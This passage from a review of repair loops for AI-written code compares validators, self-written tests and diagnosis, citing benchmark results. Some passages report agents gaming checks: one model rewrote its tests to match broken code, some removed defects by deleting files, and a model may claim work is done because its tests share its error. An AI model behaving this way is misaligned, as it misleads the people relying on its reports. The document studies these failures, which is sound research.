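The counts for the outside repositories probably include more false alarms. The dependency detector assumes that a Python package is installed and imported under the same name, but some popular packages use different names (PyYAML is imported as `yaml`). Developers also often keep secret keys out of the repository and set them on the hosting platform, so an undeclared key does not prove that the deployed program is broken. Still, the tool found something in 35 of the 43 repositories, and those findings are unlikely to all be false alarms.

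The rule that matters most for version B concerns guards. If $R$ is the set of security-critical routes and $M$ the guards they require, the rule is

$$\forall r \in R:\ \text{guarded\_by}(r, M)$$

In words, every security-critical route must pass through its required guard. The tool has no list of required guards, so it infers them from what neighbouring routes do:

1. It groups routes by the resource in their address, for example all routes under `/refunds`, and sets aside groups that are normally public, such as documentation.
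2. In each group of at least four routes, it finds the most common guard.
3. If at least 90% of the routes in the group have that guard, it reports any remaining route that can change data.

This detector found nothing in either set of code. Mothukuri and Parizi suggest that the projects had few large groups of individually guarded routes, and that most applied their login check once for the whole application.

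The thresholds could also explain why the detector reported nothing. In a group of $n$ routes with one unguarded, the share that has the guard is $(n-1)/n$, which reaches 90% only when $n$ is at least 10. The detector therefore cannot report anything in a group of four to nine routes, despite the stated minimum of four. Its zero result is not evidence that models include the guards, and DryRun tested coding agents and found login checks missing from WebSocket connections. The detector also would not help with the refund service, because there are no neighbouring routes to compare with its single refund route.

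Another detector reports disconnected middleware, meaning middleware that the application registers but no route file imports. This fault is one of four in the cross-file category, whose 18 findings all came from GPT-4o. Because the detector checks only registered middleware, it would miss the sanctions function in version B, which nothing registers. It would probably also miss the unconnected rate limiters in DryRun's test.

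### Structural requirements that cause visible failures

Structural difficulty does not always produce silent failures. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the server for a blogging platform, with the same 19 operations, in eight web frameworks. They then imposed as many as three structural requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database, and a particular object-relational mapper (a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows). The same 291 test assertions applied throughout, and separate validators checked the structural requirements.

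Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of the assertions when only the framework was fixed. With all three requirements added, they lost 30 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from about 14 to 46 points. MiniMax-M2.5 in the OpenHands agent had the highest final score, but it still fell from 95.6% to 78.6% of the assertions, and only 8.3% of its runs passed everything. Scores did not always fall with each added requirement, as GPT-5.2 passed 27.1% with two requirements and 48.0% with three.

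The database requirements lowered scores the most, by an average of 19.3 points for PostgreSQL and 14.3 for SQLite. Requiring the layered architecture lowered them by 9.1 points, and requiring the mapper by about one. In the two models whose failures the researchers classified, about 71% of failed runs had a server that started and answered requests but behaved incorrectly, often because a database query returned the wrong rows. These agents had included the required component but used it incorrectly, and ordinary tests exposed the mistakes.

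That counts against any general claim that structural errors are invisible. It does not show that a repair loop would fix them, because the agents never received the test suite's results. The models are also several generations old.

Violations of the structural requirements seemed rare. Setting the score of every violating run to zero changed no average by more than 2.7 points. However, the validators only searched the program text for patterns. The validator for the mapper accepted any program that imported the right library, even if the program then sent its own queries straight to the database. As Dente and colleagues argue, violations that the validators missed cannot have caused the decline in test scores, but the number of missed violations is unknown.

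### Tests that models write for themselves

If the existing checks miss a fault, a developer could ask the model to write better ones, but early results were discouraging. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, from January 2025, compared repair using a benchmark's own tests with repair using ten tests that the model wrote from the problem description. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on an extended version of HumanEval when the model received full details of each failed test.

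| Model | First attempt | After two rounds, benchmark's tests | After two rounds, model's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 |

The main problem was that correct programs failed incorrect tests. About 90% of the expected outputs that GPT-4o wrote were correct, but only 59% of its test suites were entirely correct, and one wrong test is enough to make a correct program fail. Of all its first programs, 33.5% were correct but failed its tests, 9.8% were wrong and failed, and only 2.4% were wrong and passed. Roughly three in four repairs therefore started with a program that was already correct.

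On harder contest problems, more of the programs were wrong, so a failed test was more likely to indicate a real error. Over two rounds on these problems, GPT-4o gained 3.1 points when told only that its program had failed, and 2.0 points when also given the details, some of which were false.

Current agents write far more accurate tests, but the tests miss many errors. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. They then ran the suites on mutants, which are copies of the applications altered to break a single requirement each.

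| Model | Tests that are valid | Mutants that the tests catch | Reference tests that the model's own implementation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The best models could build most of an application correctly from the specification, but their tests missed nearly half of the planted faults. Access to a working copy of the application did not help, though more reasoning effort did. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the planted faults at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest.

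Many test suites were too small or left out the necessary combination of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the mutant ignored the second. Sol's test supplied only one path, so the mutant passed. Similarly, the test with a single refund of 600 misses version C, whose fault also appears only when a test supplies two inputs.

Egashira and colleagues designed these mutants to be hard to catch, refining them to disturb as little other behaviour as possible, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. The scores measure how thoroughly a suite covers a specification, and agents' own mistakes may well be easier to catch.

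### Checks that copy the program's mistake

A model in a repair loop can usually see the program when it writes its tests. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the checks a model writes. In each of 291 tasks, they gave an agent one requirement, a repository and an existing implementation, and asked it to write checks that enforce the requirement. They ran the checks on an implementation that violated the requirement but passed the project's original tests, on a correct implementation, and on correct alternatives that differed in ways the requirement allowed. They called a set of checks faithful if it rejected the incorrect implementation and accepted all the others.

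| Agent's model | Rejected the broken implementation | Rejected a correct one | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the fault, the checks by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still accepted about three quarters of the broken implementations they had previously missed, so the inputs were not the main weakness. With such inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught about two thirds of the broken implementations they had previously missed.

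Egashira and colleagues attribute more of the failures to missing inputs, probably because their agents had to cover a whole specification, typically more than 5,000 words long. Zhong and colleagues supplied one requirement at a time, so each was hard to overlook but could still be checked incorrectly.

In these results, the agents saw the correct implementation. Zhong and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the broken implementation without telling them. The share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rejected the broken implementation in 33% of these tasks, down from 66%. When its checks conflicted with the code, it usually concluded that the checks were wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to conclude that the code was wrong, so they still caught most of the broken implementations. But their checks also rejected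 the correct implementation in 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

A model that has just written version C is in the same position as these agents. It may report that the work is done because its own tests contain the same mistake as the program.

Few of the tasks resemble version B. In 32 of them, the function had to call particular other components correctly or take a value from a particular source, and in two, the order of events mattered. One of the 32 comes from MLflow, a machine-learning library, where a function must pass the user's settings to a model that grades answers. The broken implementation made the call with default settings instead. The returned value does not show which settings the function used, so a check must inspect the call to detect the error. Because so few tasks are of this kind, the overall faithfulness rate may be a poor guide to how well agents write checks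 for missing calls.

### Repeated attempts and model reviewers

Comparing several attempts at the same task can't reliably replace a check, because silent failures often repeat the same mistake. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when an agent fails silently on a task, it tends to produce nearly the same wrong patch on each of five runs. The obvious reading of the task leads away from the right fix, and the agent adopts that reading every time. Vaccarino and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 logic problems. About 23% of its first attempts were wrong, but its three samples disagreed on only seven problems.

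A different model helps somewhat more. In *Confident and Wrong*, GPT-5 and Llama 4 both failed silently on about half of the tasks where either did. At least three of the four models tested failed silently on seven tasks, but on 16 others only one model did, and a second model could have exposed those failures.

Model reviewers can miss real faults and flag correct programs. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a study of missing permission checks in web applications, describes a model that reads a faulty endpoint and reports no authorization flaw. Asked directly whether the code restricts deletion, the model cites a condition that only looks like a permission check. On the logic problems of Vaccarino and colleagues, reviewers flagged every wrong program but also 90.6% of the correct ones, so a flag does little to distinguish between them.

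Some newer tools give the model a narrower job. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, the model may mark any data access as needing a guard, but only a check confirmed by a symbolic verifier can clear it, so code that merely resembles a check no longer counts. *ABSENTIA* (2026) has agents search the whole application systematically by mapping each route to the code behind it. Its benchmark contains 30 published access-control flaws, and a tool gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the fixed one, so a reviewer that flags nearly everything would score badly.

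Vaccarino and colleagues' system, DRAGO, runs fixed checks on the program and asks the model only to repair what they flag. For example, the checks can prove that a planning goal is impossible to reach, or detect that the problem mentions more objects than the program declares. On the logic problems, they flagged 95.3% of the wrong programs but also 42.6% of the correct ones. Across all the benchmarks, DRAGO raised accuracy by 12.9 points over a single attempt and by 8.7 points over repair guided by a model's own review.

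DRAGO's main weakness is detecting omitted requirements. If the model leaves out a goal in a planning problem, the solver still finds a plan for the remaining goals. The run is normal, so DRAGO can detect the omission only if one of its fixed rules happens to compare that part of the problem statement with the program. The same is true of version B, which pays a listed payee exactly as it pays everyone else.

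## Repair when the validator checks the structure

A test reveals the fault in version B only if it sends a refund to a listed payee. A structural validator can find the same fault without running a refund, because it checks how the parts of a program are connected, for example that every route passes through its guard. In most of the experiments that gave models feedback from a structural validator, the models repaired most of the reported faults.

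### Circuits that run with a loose terminal

Electronic circuits make a good test because their structure is explicit. A circuit is a list of components and the nodes where their terminals meet. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, GPT-4o-mini designed 150 circuits from written descriptions. A validator checked that each circuit had a ground connection, that no source was shorted, and that every node joined at least two terminals. If a circuit failed, the model received a description of the violations and could revise the circuit a limited number of times. The finished circuits then went to ngspice, a widely used circuit simulator.

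| | Simulator ran the circuit | Simulator rejected the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted the connections | 117 | 7 |
| Validator rejected the connections | 16 | 10 |

The 16 circuits in the lower left ran without an error or a warning. Twelve of them contained exactly the requested components but left one terminal unconnected. They correspond to version B, and a loop that used only the simulator would have accepted them.

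A voltage divider shows how wrong the results of such a circuit can be. This one has a 5-volt source and two equal resistors:

```
V1 in 0 5
R1 in a 1k
R2 a 0 1k
```

Each line gives a component, the two nodes it connects and its value, and node 0 is ground. The resistors share the 5 volts in proportion to their resistance, so the voltage at node a is

$$V_a = 5 \times \frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2} = 5 \times \frac{1000}{1000 + 1000} = 2.50 \text{ V}$$

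If the last line is changed to `R2 a b 1k` and nothing else connects to node b, R2 has a loose end, so no current can flow through it or through R1. R1 therefore causes no voltage drop, and node a sits at 5.00 volts, twice the correct value. The simulator returns answers for both circuits without a warning. The validator reports the second circuit because only one terminal connects to node b.

The seven circuits in the upper right show a flaw in the validator, which counts the terminals at each node but does not check whether direct current can reach the node. A node where two capacitors meet has two terminals, so it passes, even though capacitors block direct current. The simulator cannot solve such a circuit and reports an error.

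### What repair fixed in the circuits

The study measured the effect of repair by comparing 45 circuits before and after the model revised them. Both versions of each circuit came from the same first attempt, so variation between first attempts could not explain the difference.

| Check | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid connections | 18 (40.0%) | 38 (84.4%) | +20 |
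| Runs in the simulator | 35 (77.8%) | 41 (91.1%) | +6 |
| Has the requested components | 30 (66.7%) | 32 (71.1%) | +2 |

Repair corrected the connections in 20 of the 27 invalid circuits and broke none of the valid ones. This result, from a small 2024 model, is strong evidence against the claim that repair loops cannot fix structural mismatches. The sample is small, but the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the final rate of valid circuits is still 71%.

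The other two rows improved much less. Seven more circuits ran in the simulator and one stopped running, which could be due to chance. After repair, 13 of the 45 circuits still lacked the requested components, probably because the loop reported only faulty connections. A missing component led to feedback only if its absence left something else loose, so the model usually got no feedback about it. Similarly, a validator that checks connections could prompt a repair of version B, but it would accept version C because the parts it does have are properly connected.

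The loop also failed to repair some faults that the validator reported. The model attempted repairs on 67 of the 150 circuits and reached valid connections in 44 of them (66%). The 23 failures include all 16 circuits that the simulator ran without reporting an error. In those cases, the model received a description of the broken connection but still did not fix it.

One repair worsened a circuit in which a microcontroller reads a temperature sensor. The first version had a loose node but ran in the simulator. The model added a resistor to connect the node, which satisfied the validator, but the new circuit left the sensor's source shorted, and the simulator rejected it.

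The study repeated the 150 tasks with a stronger model, muse-spark-1.2-contributor. All of its finished circuits had valid connections and 95.3% had the requested components, compared with 82.7% and 74.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The stronger model mostly avoided these faults from the start, so the loop had to repair only three circuits, which are too few to show much about how well the model repairs them. The validator still missed the capacitor problem. With both models, one circuit with this problem passed validation and then failed in the simulator with the same error message.

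The design format prevented another structural fault, references to subcircuits that the file never defines. When GPT-4o-mini wrote simulator files directly, without the component list, 79 of 150 failed to run, and 23 of those contained such a reference. The program that translates component lists into simulator files blocks these references before they reach the simulator.

### Coding agents and architecture rules

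In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) ran a similar comparison on software. The test set had 25 pull requests (proposed changes) for ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Others broke an architecture rule, for example that the data layer must not import a web route or that a new command must come with a test. Three Claude models tried to repair each pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of the violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch.

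| Model | Visible defects repaired, alone | Visible defects repaired, with findings | Architecture defects repaired, alone | Architecture defects repaired, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Fable 5.1 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

Without the validator's findings, the models repaired nearly every visible defect but fewer than half of the architecture defects. When they were given the findings, they repaired most of the architecture defects as well. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in discovering the rule, since the models could usually fix the code once they knew which rule it broke and where.

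A run counted as a repair only if the defect was gone and the new files were still there, because agents often removed a defect by deleting the file that contained it. Wynter later also required the code to compile and keep its feature. By that stricter measure, the repair rate over all 25 pull requests rose from 26% without findings to 69% with them for Haiku, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet, and from 45% to 93% for Fable.

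The findings may not explain all of the improvement, because agents with findings also had different instructions and could make a second attempt if violations remained. Wynter also works for the company that develops the checker, although a separate program scored the repairs and the results of every run are public.

The defect remained at the end of 16 of the runs with findings. The most common problem, in ten of these runs, was a missing test that the project requires. In four others, a change had made a function argument required but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of those calls. Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired this defect in all five runs without findings. An incomplete report can therefore be worse than no report, at least for a weak model that treats it as a full list.

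### Faults planted in correct designs

Two other systems repaired every fault in their tests, and both tests used faults that the researchers had planted.

In *SparseCraft*, Samartha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which Claude Opus 5.5 redesigns a hardware accelerator, a chip component that speeds up one kind of calculation. Each design has to pass a series of checks, including a simulation and a comparison of every output with the correct result. If a design fails, a repair agent receives the evidence from the failed check, the current and previous designs, and a record of earlier repair attempts. The agent may change the design only if it can name the cause of the failure.

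None of the designs in the main experiments failed a check, so the repair agent had nothing to repair. To test it, Samartha and colleagues planted one fault in each of ten working designs. The faults included compile errors, wrong outputs, a hang and a memory overflow. The agent fixed all ten at the first attempt, for about $2 in total.

One of the ten closely resembles an unwired stage. The hardware code contained a correct change, but the setting that switches it on was missing, so the change never reached the hardware. The agent repaired it, so such repairs are possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they succeed. The researchers also included a design that the agent could have fixed only by undoing the intended change, and it correctly declined.

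In *Agent4FreeFem*, Cui, Gong and Zhu (2026) describe a system that writes programs for engineering problems, such as finding the best shape for a load-bearing wall. They planted one defect from each of six classes in eight working programs, for 48 tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired all 48, averaging between 1.1 and 2.0 rounds, depending on the class.

The "program structure" class, one of the six, covers import order, the declaration of the problem's domain, the problem's name, and comments. It does not cover missing stages or missing calls, so the 48 repairs are weaker evidence about structural mismatches than the name suggests. The six classes also come from the list of faults that the system's own checks are meant to detect, and a repair counted as successful when those checks passed. The experiment therefore shows that the model can satisfy the checks, but it could not have exposed a fault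 that they miss.

The system's ordinary runs are more informative because the model made the mistakes itself. Its first program for the load-bearing wall did not declare several constants. The checks reported this, and the first repair added the declarations. All 32 problems in the main test passed within the limit of ten repairs per stage.

The loop also depended on the information it carried from round to round. In a separate test of the stage that writes the problem specification, all eight cases passed with the full system. Six passed when the model could not see its earlier repairs, and some of these runs alternated between the same errors. Only two passed without the manual that explains the format and the physics.

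Planted faults are easier to repair than many natural ones because the rest of the design is correct and contains clues about what the damaged part should look like. There is also only one fault, and the researcher knows that a small edit will fix it. In *SparseCraft*, seven of the nine repairs that could be compared with the original hardware code matched it exactly. When a model makes a structural mistake itself, it may have misread the task, and if so, the surrounding code can contain the same misreading.

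Repair rates for natural faults are lower. GPT-4o-mini corrected the connections in 66% of its own invalid circuits, and validation feedback fixed 28 of the 48 failed software models described earlier (58%). In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 46 real faults that let web application users see or change things they should not. A repair had to block the attack and leave legitimate requests working.

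Given a description of the fault and one attempt, eight models repaired 37.7% of the faults on average. Their average rose to 66.0% with two tools that handled patches that failed to apply and helped the models find the relevant code. The best coding agent, Claude Code, repaired 79.0%. These figures cover wrong permission checks as well as missing ones, and the models started from a written report of the fault instead of a validator's message. Still, the results suggest that current agents can repair most, but far from all, known faults of this kind.

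### A frozen specification as the check

A large change to existing software may have no test or rule that describes the new structure. Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, instead used a written specification to change a coding tool with 717,725 lines of code. Much of the code relied on an on-screen panel staying open while an AI request was running. The task was to let users close the panel and reopen it later without losing or repeating any output.

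The work, done by an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, took three days and cost $2,430:

1. The agent wrote a specification from a plain description of the desired behaviour.
2. In 14 cycles, new sessions of the agent compared the specification with the existing code and corrected it about 85 times. The number of files it covered grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze it.
3. The agent wrote the code, and a separate session fixed compile errors and failing unit tests.
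4. In 17 further cycles, new sessions compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected the differences.

The last stage produced 116 corrections, even though the code had already been through the compile-and-test loop. Abenhaïm ran the program only after the seventeenth cycle and saw no bugs then or in about 30 later sessions. The project's existing unit tests also showed no regressions.

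The corrections per cycle were 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0. Abenhaïm's rule was to stop after two cycles in a row with no findings. One cycle with few findings would probably have been a poor signal to stop. The fifth cycle found only two problems, but later cycles found 62 more, and the fifteenth found ten after five cycles with three or four each. Some of the later problems may have been new faults that earlier corrections introduced.

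The case is encouraging but weak evidence about structural repair. It had no comparison run, so we don't know how the agent would have done with fewer cycles or with ordinary tests. Abenhaïm designed the agent, carried out the work and reported the result, and his company distributes the tool. He describes the 116 corrections as fixing architectural defects and subtle deviations, but doesn't say how many involved missing parts or connections.

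The check was also less independent than a validator because the same model wrote the specification, wrote the code and compared the two. Freezing the specification stopped the agent from changing it to fit the code, but no cycle would have corrected a wrong decision in the specification. When a reader of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* asked Abenhaïm how he knew that the agent had made the right design choices, he answered that he didn't know.

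### A rule for version B

The refund service needs a rule that connects two of its functions: on every path to `pay`, the program must first call `refuse_if_sanctioned` with the same payee. Version B breaks this rule, and a validator could report the fault like this:

```
refund(), line 4: pay(payee, amount)
Expected: refuse_if_sanctioned(payee) earlier on every path to this call
Found:    no call to refuse_if_sanctioned
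```

Unlike a failed test, this message points directly to the missing call, and the repair is to add one line.

The exact wording of the rule matters. The table compares three wordings on version B and on two bad repairs that a model might make.

| Rule | Version B | Repair that calls the check after paying | Repair that checks the customer instead of the payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something outside the tests calls `refuse_if_sanctioned` | **Reports a fault** | Accepts | Accepts |
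| A call to it comes before every payment | **Reports a fault** | **Reports a fault** | Accepts |
| A call to it with the same payee comes before every payment | **Reports a fault** | **Reports a fault** | **Reports a fault** |

The first rule is the easiest to implement, since a general tool that looks for unused functions could apply it without any sanctions-specific logic. It has to ignore tests, or a unit test of the function would count as a use. Even then, any call the model adds outside the tests will satisfy it. A repair loop needs the strictest rule, because the model will stop editing once the validator reports no more problems.

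Even the strictest rule covers only the connection, so it accepts versions A and C, which both check the payee correctly but get the daily limit wrong. It also cannot check whether the sanctions list is complete. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs AI agents, similarly found that fixed rules were good at finding entry points with no permission check, which have a recognisable shape in the code, but did badly when the answer depended on who should have access or whether a list of forbidden items was complete.

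### Who writes the rule

No general-purpose tool contains the sanctions rule. Wynter ran nine free analysis tools, with their standard settings, on the 31 planted defects, and together they found eight. CodeAssure found all 31, at least in part, but its configuration already included each project's rules and the types of rule that the defects broke. Giving a tool the project's rules therefore helps a lot, but someone has to write them down first.

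Projects often define architecture rules but rarely test them, according to the research reviewed in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). In one survey of 395 developers, most architecture documents were incomplete, informal and out of date. Liu and colleagues say that for access control, the source code is often the only real record of who should be allowed to do what. If the code is wrong, a rule derived from it can be wrong too.

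A model can turn existing written instructions into rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) did this for 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a model had compiled from the projects' documentation and settings. The system produced 788 checks on commands, code style and architecture. GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 tasks, with up to five rounds to correct any violations. With feedback from the checks, 88.3% of its final patches had no violations, compared with 67.0% without feedback and 50.3% with comments from a model reviewer. None of the remaining violations concerned architecture.

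However, the same checks provided the feedback and graded the result, and they were sometimes wrong. Human reviewers judged about 83% of a sample of 384 reported violations to be correct.

False reports are a serious problem in a repair loop because models tend to obey them. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used a security rule that warns against accepting connections from any network address. Their test tasks required that setting, and they prompted the models to put the task first. The models still removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, which typically made the application unreachable.

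A developer who thinks of the sanctions rule for the refund service could just as easily write the missing test, which attempts a refund to a listed payee. Either would expose version B. The rule becomes more useful as the program grows. If a model later adds a function that pays refunds in bulk without the sanctions check, the old test still passes, but the rule reports the new call to `pay`.

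## From a failure message to the cause

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into the abilities to detect, locate, and correct an error. In a repair loop, the tests and validators detect the error, but the model still has to locate and correct it.

*SHERLOC* (2026) studied five models in two agent frameworks and found that agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, looking for the fault before they wrote their first patch.

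### What the failed tests show

Suppose the developer of the refund service now has a suitable test for each of the three faulty versions.

| Version | Failed test | What the code needs |
|---|---|---|
| A (limit of 5,000) | One refund of 501: expected a refusal, got a payment | 500 in place of 5,000 |
| B (never calls its sanctions check) | Refund of 100 to a listed payee: expected a refusal, got a payment | A call to `refuse_if_sanctioned` |
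| C (no daily total) | Second refund of 300 on one day: expected a refusal, got a payment | A stored total, a step that updates it, and a comparison that uses it |

With version A, finding the wrong limit also reveals the correction, because the specification gives the right number.

The message for version B describes a symptom that could have at least four causes. The payee could be missing from the program's copy of the list, the function could compare names wrongly, some other code could catch the refusal and carry on, or nothing could call the function. Two steps are enough to find the right one:

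1. Call `refuse_if_sanctioned` directly with the listed payee. It refuses, which rules out a missing entry and a faulty comparison.
2. Search for calls to the function. There are none outside the tests, so there is no refusal for other code to catch.

Neither step is difficult, but the message gives no hint of either. A model that settles on the first plausible cause will edit a correct function, and the next round will produce the same message. A current model would probably notice the missing call in a program this short just by reading the code, but in a large project the call may belong in a file that neither the message nor the sanctions function mentions.

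With version C, the model has to notice that only the second of two identical refunds was wrong and infer that the right answer depends on earlier refunds.

### The case for diagnosis as the bottleneck

The view that diagnosis is the bottleneck in repair comes largely from Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They split repair into two steps: a feedback model explained why a program had failed its tests, and a repair model used the explanation to write a new program. This let them change who wrote the explanation while keeping the repair model the same. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder set.

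They first compared repair with generating the same number of fresh programs, and found that the gains from repair were often modest and sometimes absent. If a model writes $n$ first programs and makes $r$ repairs of each one that fails, it writes at most $n + nr$ programs. On APPS, GPT-4 did slightly better with ten first programs and one repair of each than with 20 fresh programs, passing 1.05 times as often. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, it did slightly worse than with 22 fresh programs, passing 0.97 times as often. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS.

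The gains were larger when a stronger model wrote the explanation. At every budget, GPT-3.5 solved more APPS problems with explanations from GPT-4 than with its own explanations or with fresh attempts. However, GPT-4 was also better at solving the problems, so its explanations may have contained part of a solution as well as a diagnosis.

In the last experiment, 16 people explained what was wrong with 40 programs that GPT-4 had written, giving two explanations per program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation, and did the same with two explanations of its own. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

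| Problem difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Much of the difference probably comes from accuracy. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be clearly inaccurate, but only 7 of the 80 from people. If clearly inaccurate explanations never led to a successful repair, repairs using the remaining explanations would have succeeded about 56% of the time for GPT-4's and 58% for people's. That assumption is too strong, since a model can ignore bad advice, but the similar rates suggest that GPT-4 could use a good explanation about equally well whoever wrote it. People also expressed doubt in seven explanations, while GPT-4 never did.

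The experiment used old models on short, self-contained problems with complete tests. It showed that better explanations lead to more repairs, but could not show how often current models still explain their failures wrongly.

### How different kinds of feedback compare

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of feedback on 572 pieces of faulty Python code. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, had one attempt at each repair. The table shows the percentage of repairs that succeeded, averaged over three problem sets, and separately for the easiest set and for a set of real GitHub issues.

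| Feedback | Average | HumanEval | GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique from a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8 | 72.1 | 43.4 |
| Static-analysis messages | 49.2 | 81.4 | 34.9 |
| Bare notice that the code is wrong | 53.1 | 79.6 | 43.5 |
| Test results | 57.9 | 85.9 | 47.6 |
| Critique from a model that had seen the solution | 62.9 | 89.0 | 58.4 |
| Tests, static analysis, notice and informed critique together | 63.6 | 90.7 | 56.4 |

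Test results raised the average success rate by 4.8 points over a bare notice. Static-analysis messages and the uninformed critique lowered it, presumably because they drew attention to things that had not caused the failure. In one example, a function call had too many arguments. The static analyser reported unused arguments, and the model tidied those up but left the faulty call. The test's error trace identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it.

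The critiques came from models such as GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than the models it was advising. The low score for uninformed critiques therefore shows that poor advice can do harm, but it doesn't show that a strong model's own diagnosis would do the same. The informed critic had seen a correct program, so its advice could include the correction. On the GitHub issues, the repair rate was 10.8 points higher with its advice than with test results, which suggests that a failed test on real code can leave a lot unexplained. But the gap was only 0.7 points on the third problem set, which also used code from real projects.

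Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reffix*, tried to measure diagnosis and repair separately. They used 293 of the 7,633 faulty programs in their dataset to test 14 models and the rest for training. Each model received the task, the faulty program and a failed test. It then tried to repair the program without a diagnosis, after writing its own diagnosis, or with one that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written after seeing a correct program. The table gives the percentage of programs repaired by each of seven of the models.

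| Model | No written diagnosis | Own diagnosis | Diagnosis based on a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7 | 49.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.6 | 26.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 12.0 | 15.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.2 | 9.6 | 48.8 |

Most of these models improved only slightly when they wrote their own diagnosis. When given the supplied diagnosis, Qwen2.5 14B did nearly as well as DeepSeek-V3.2, which is almost 50 times larger. Di and colleagues conclude that small models are limited mainly by diagnosing the fault and large ones by writing the repair.

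The first half of that conclusion is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because the supplied text ended with guidance on the repair as well as diagnosing the fault. In one example, the guidance was to start an inner loop at `i + 1` instead of 0, which is the complete correction in words. A small model may have needed the correction as much as the cause, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The result for the large models is more informative, because they failed on at least a third of the programs even with this much help, although some of the supplied diagnoses may have been poor.

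A bad diagnosis can also mislead a strong model. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 45.7% of the programs with no written diagnosis, 55.0% with diagnoses from Gemini 3 Flash, and only 37.2% with diagnoses from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Adding a cheap model to diagnose failures could therefore make a repair loop worse.

### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li proposes a different reason why repair fails. According to the "error depth hypothesis", stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes come from misunderstanding the problem, so they are harder for the models to correct.

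The evidence comes from school mathematics, not code. Three models answered 500 word problems, and Li then asked each model to check and correct the answers it had got wrong, without telling it they were wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate, corrected 5 of its 30 wrong answers (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

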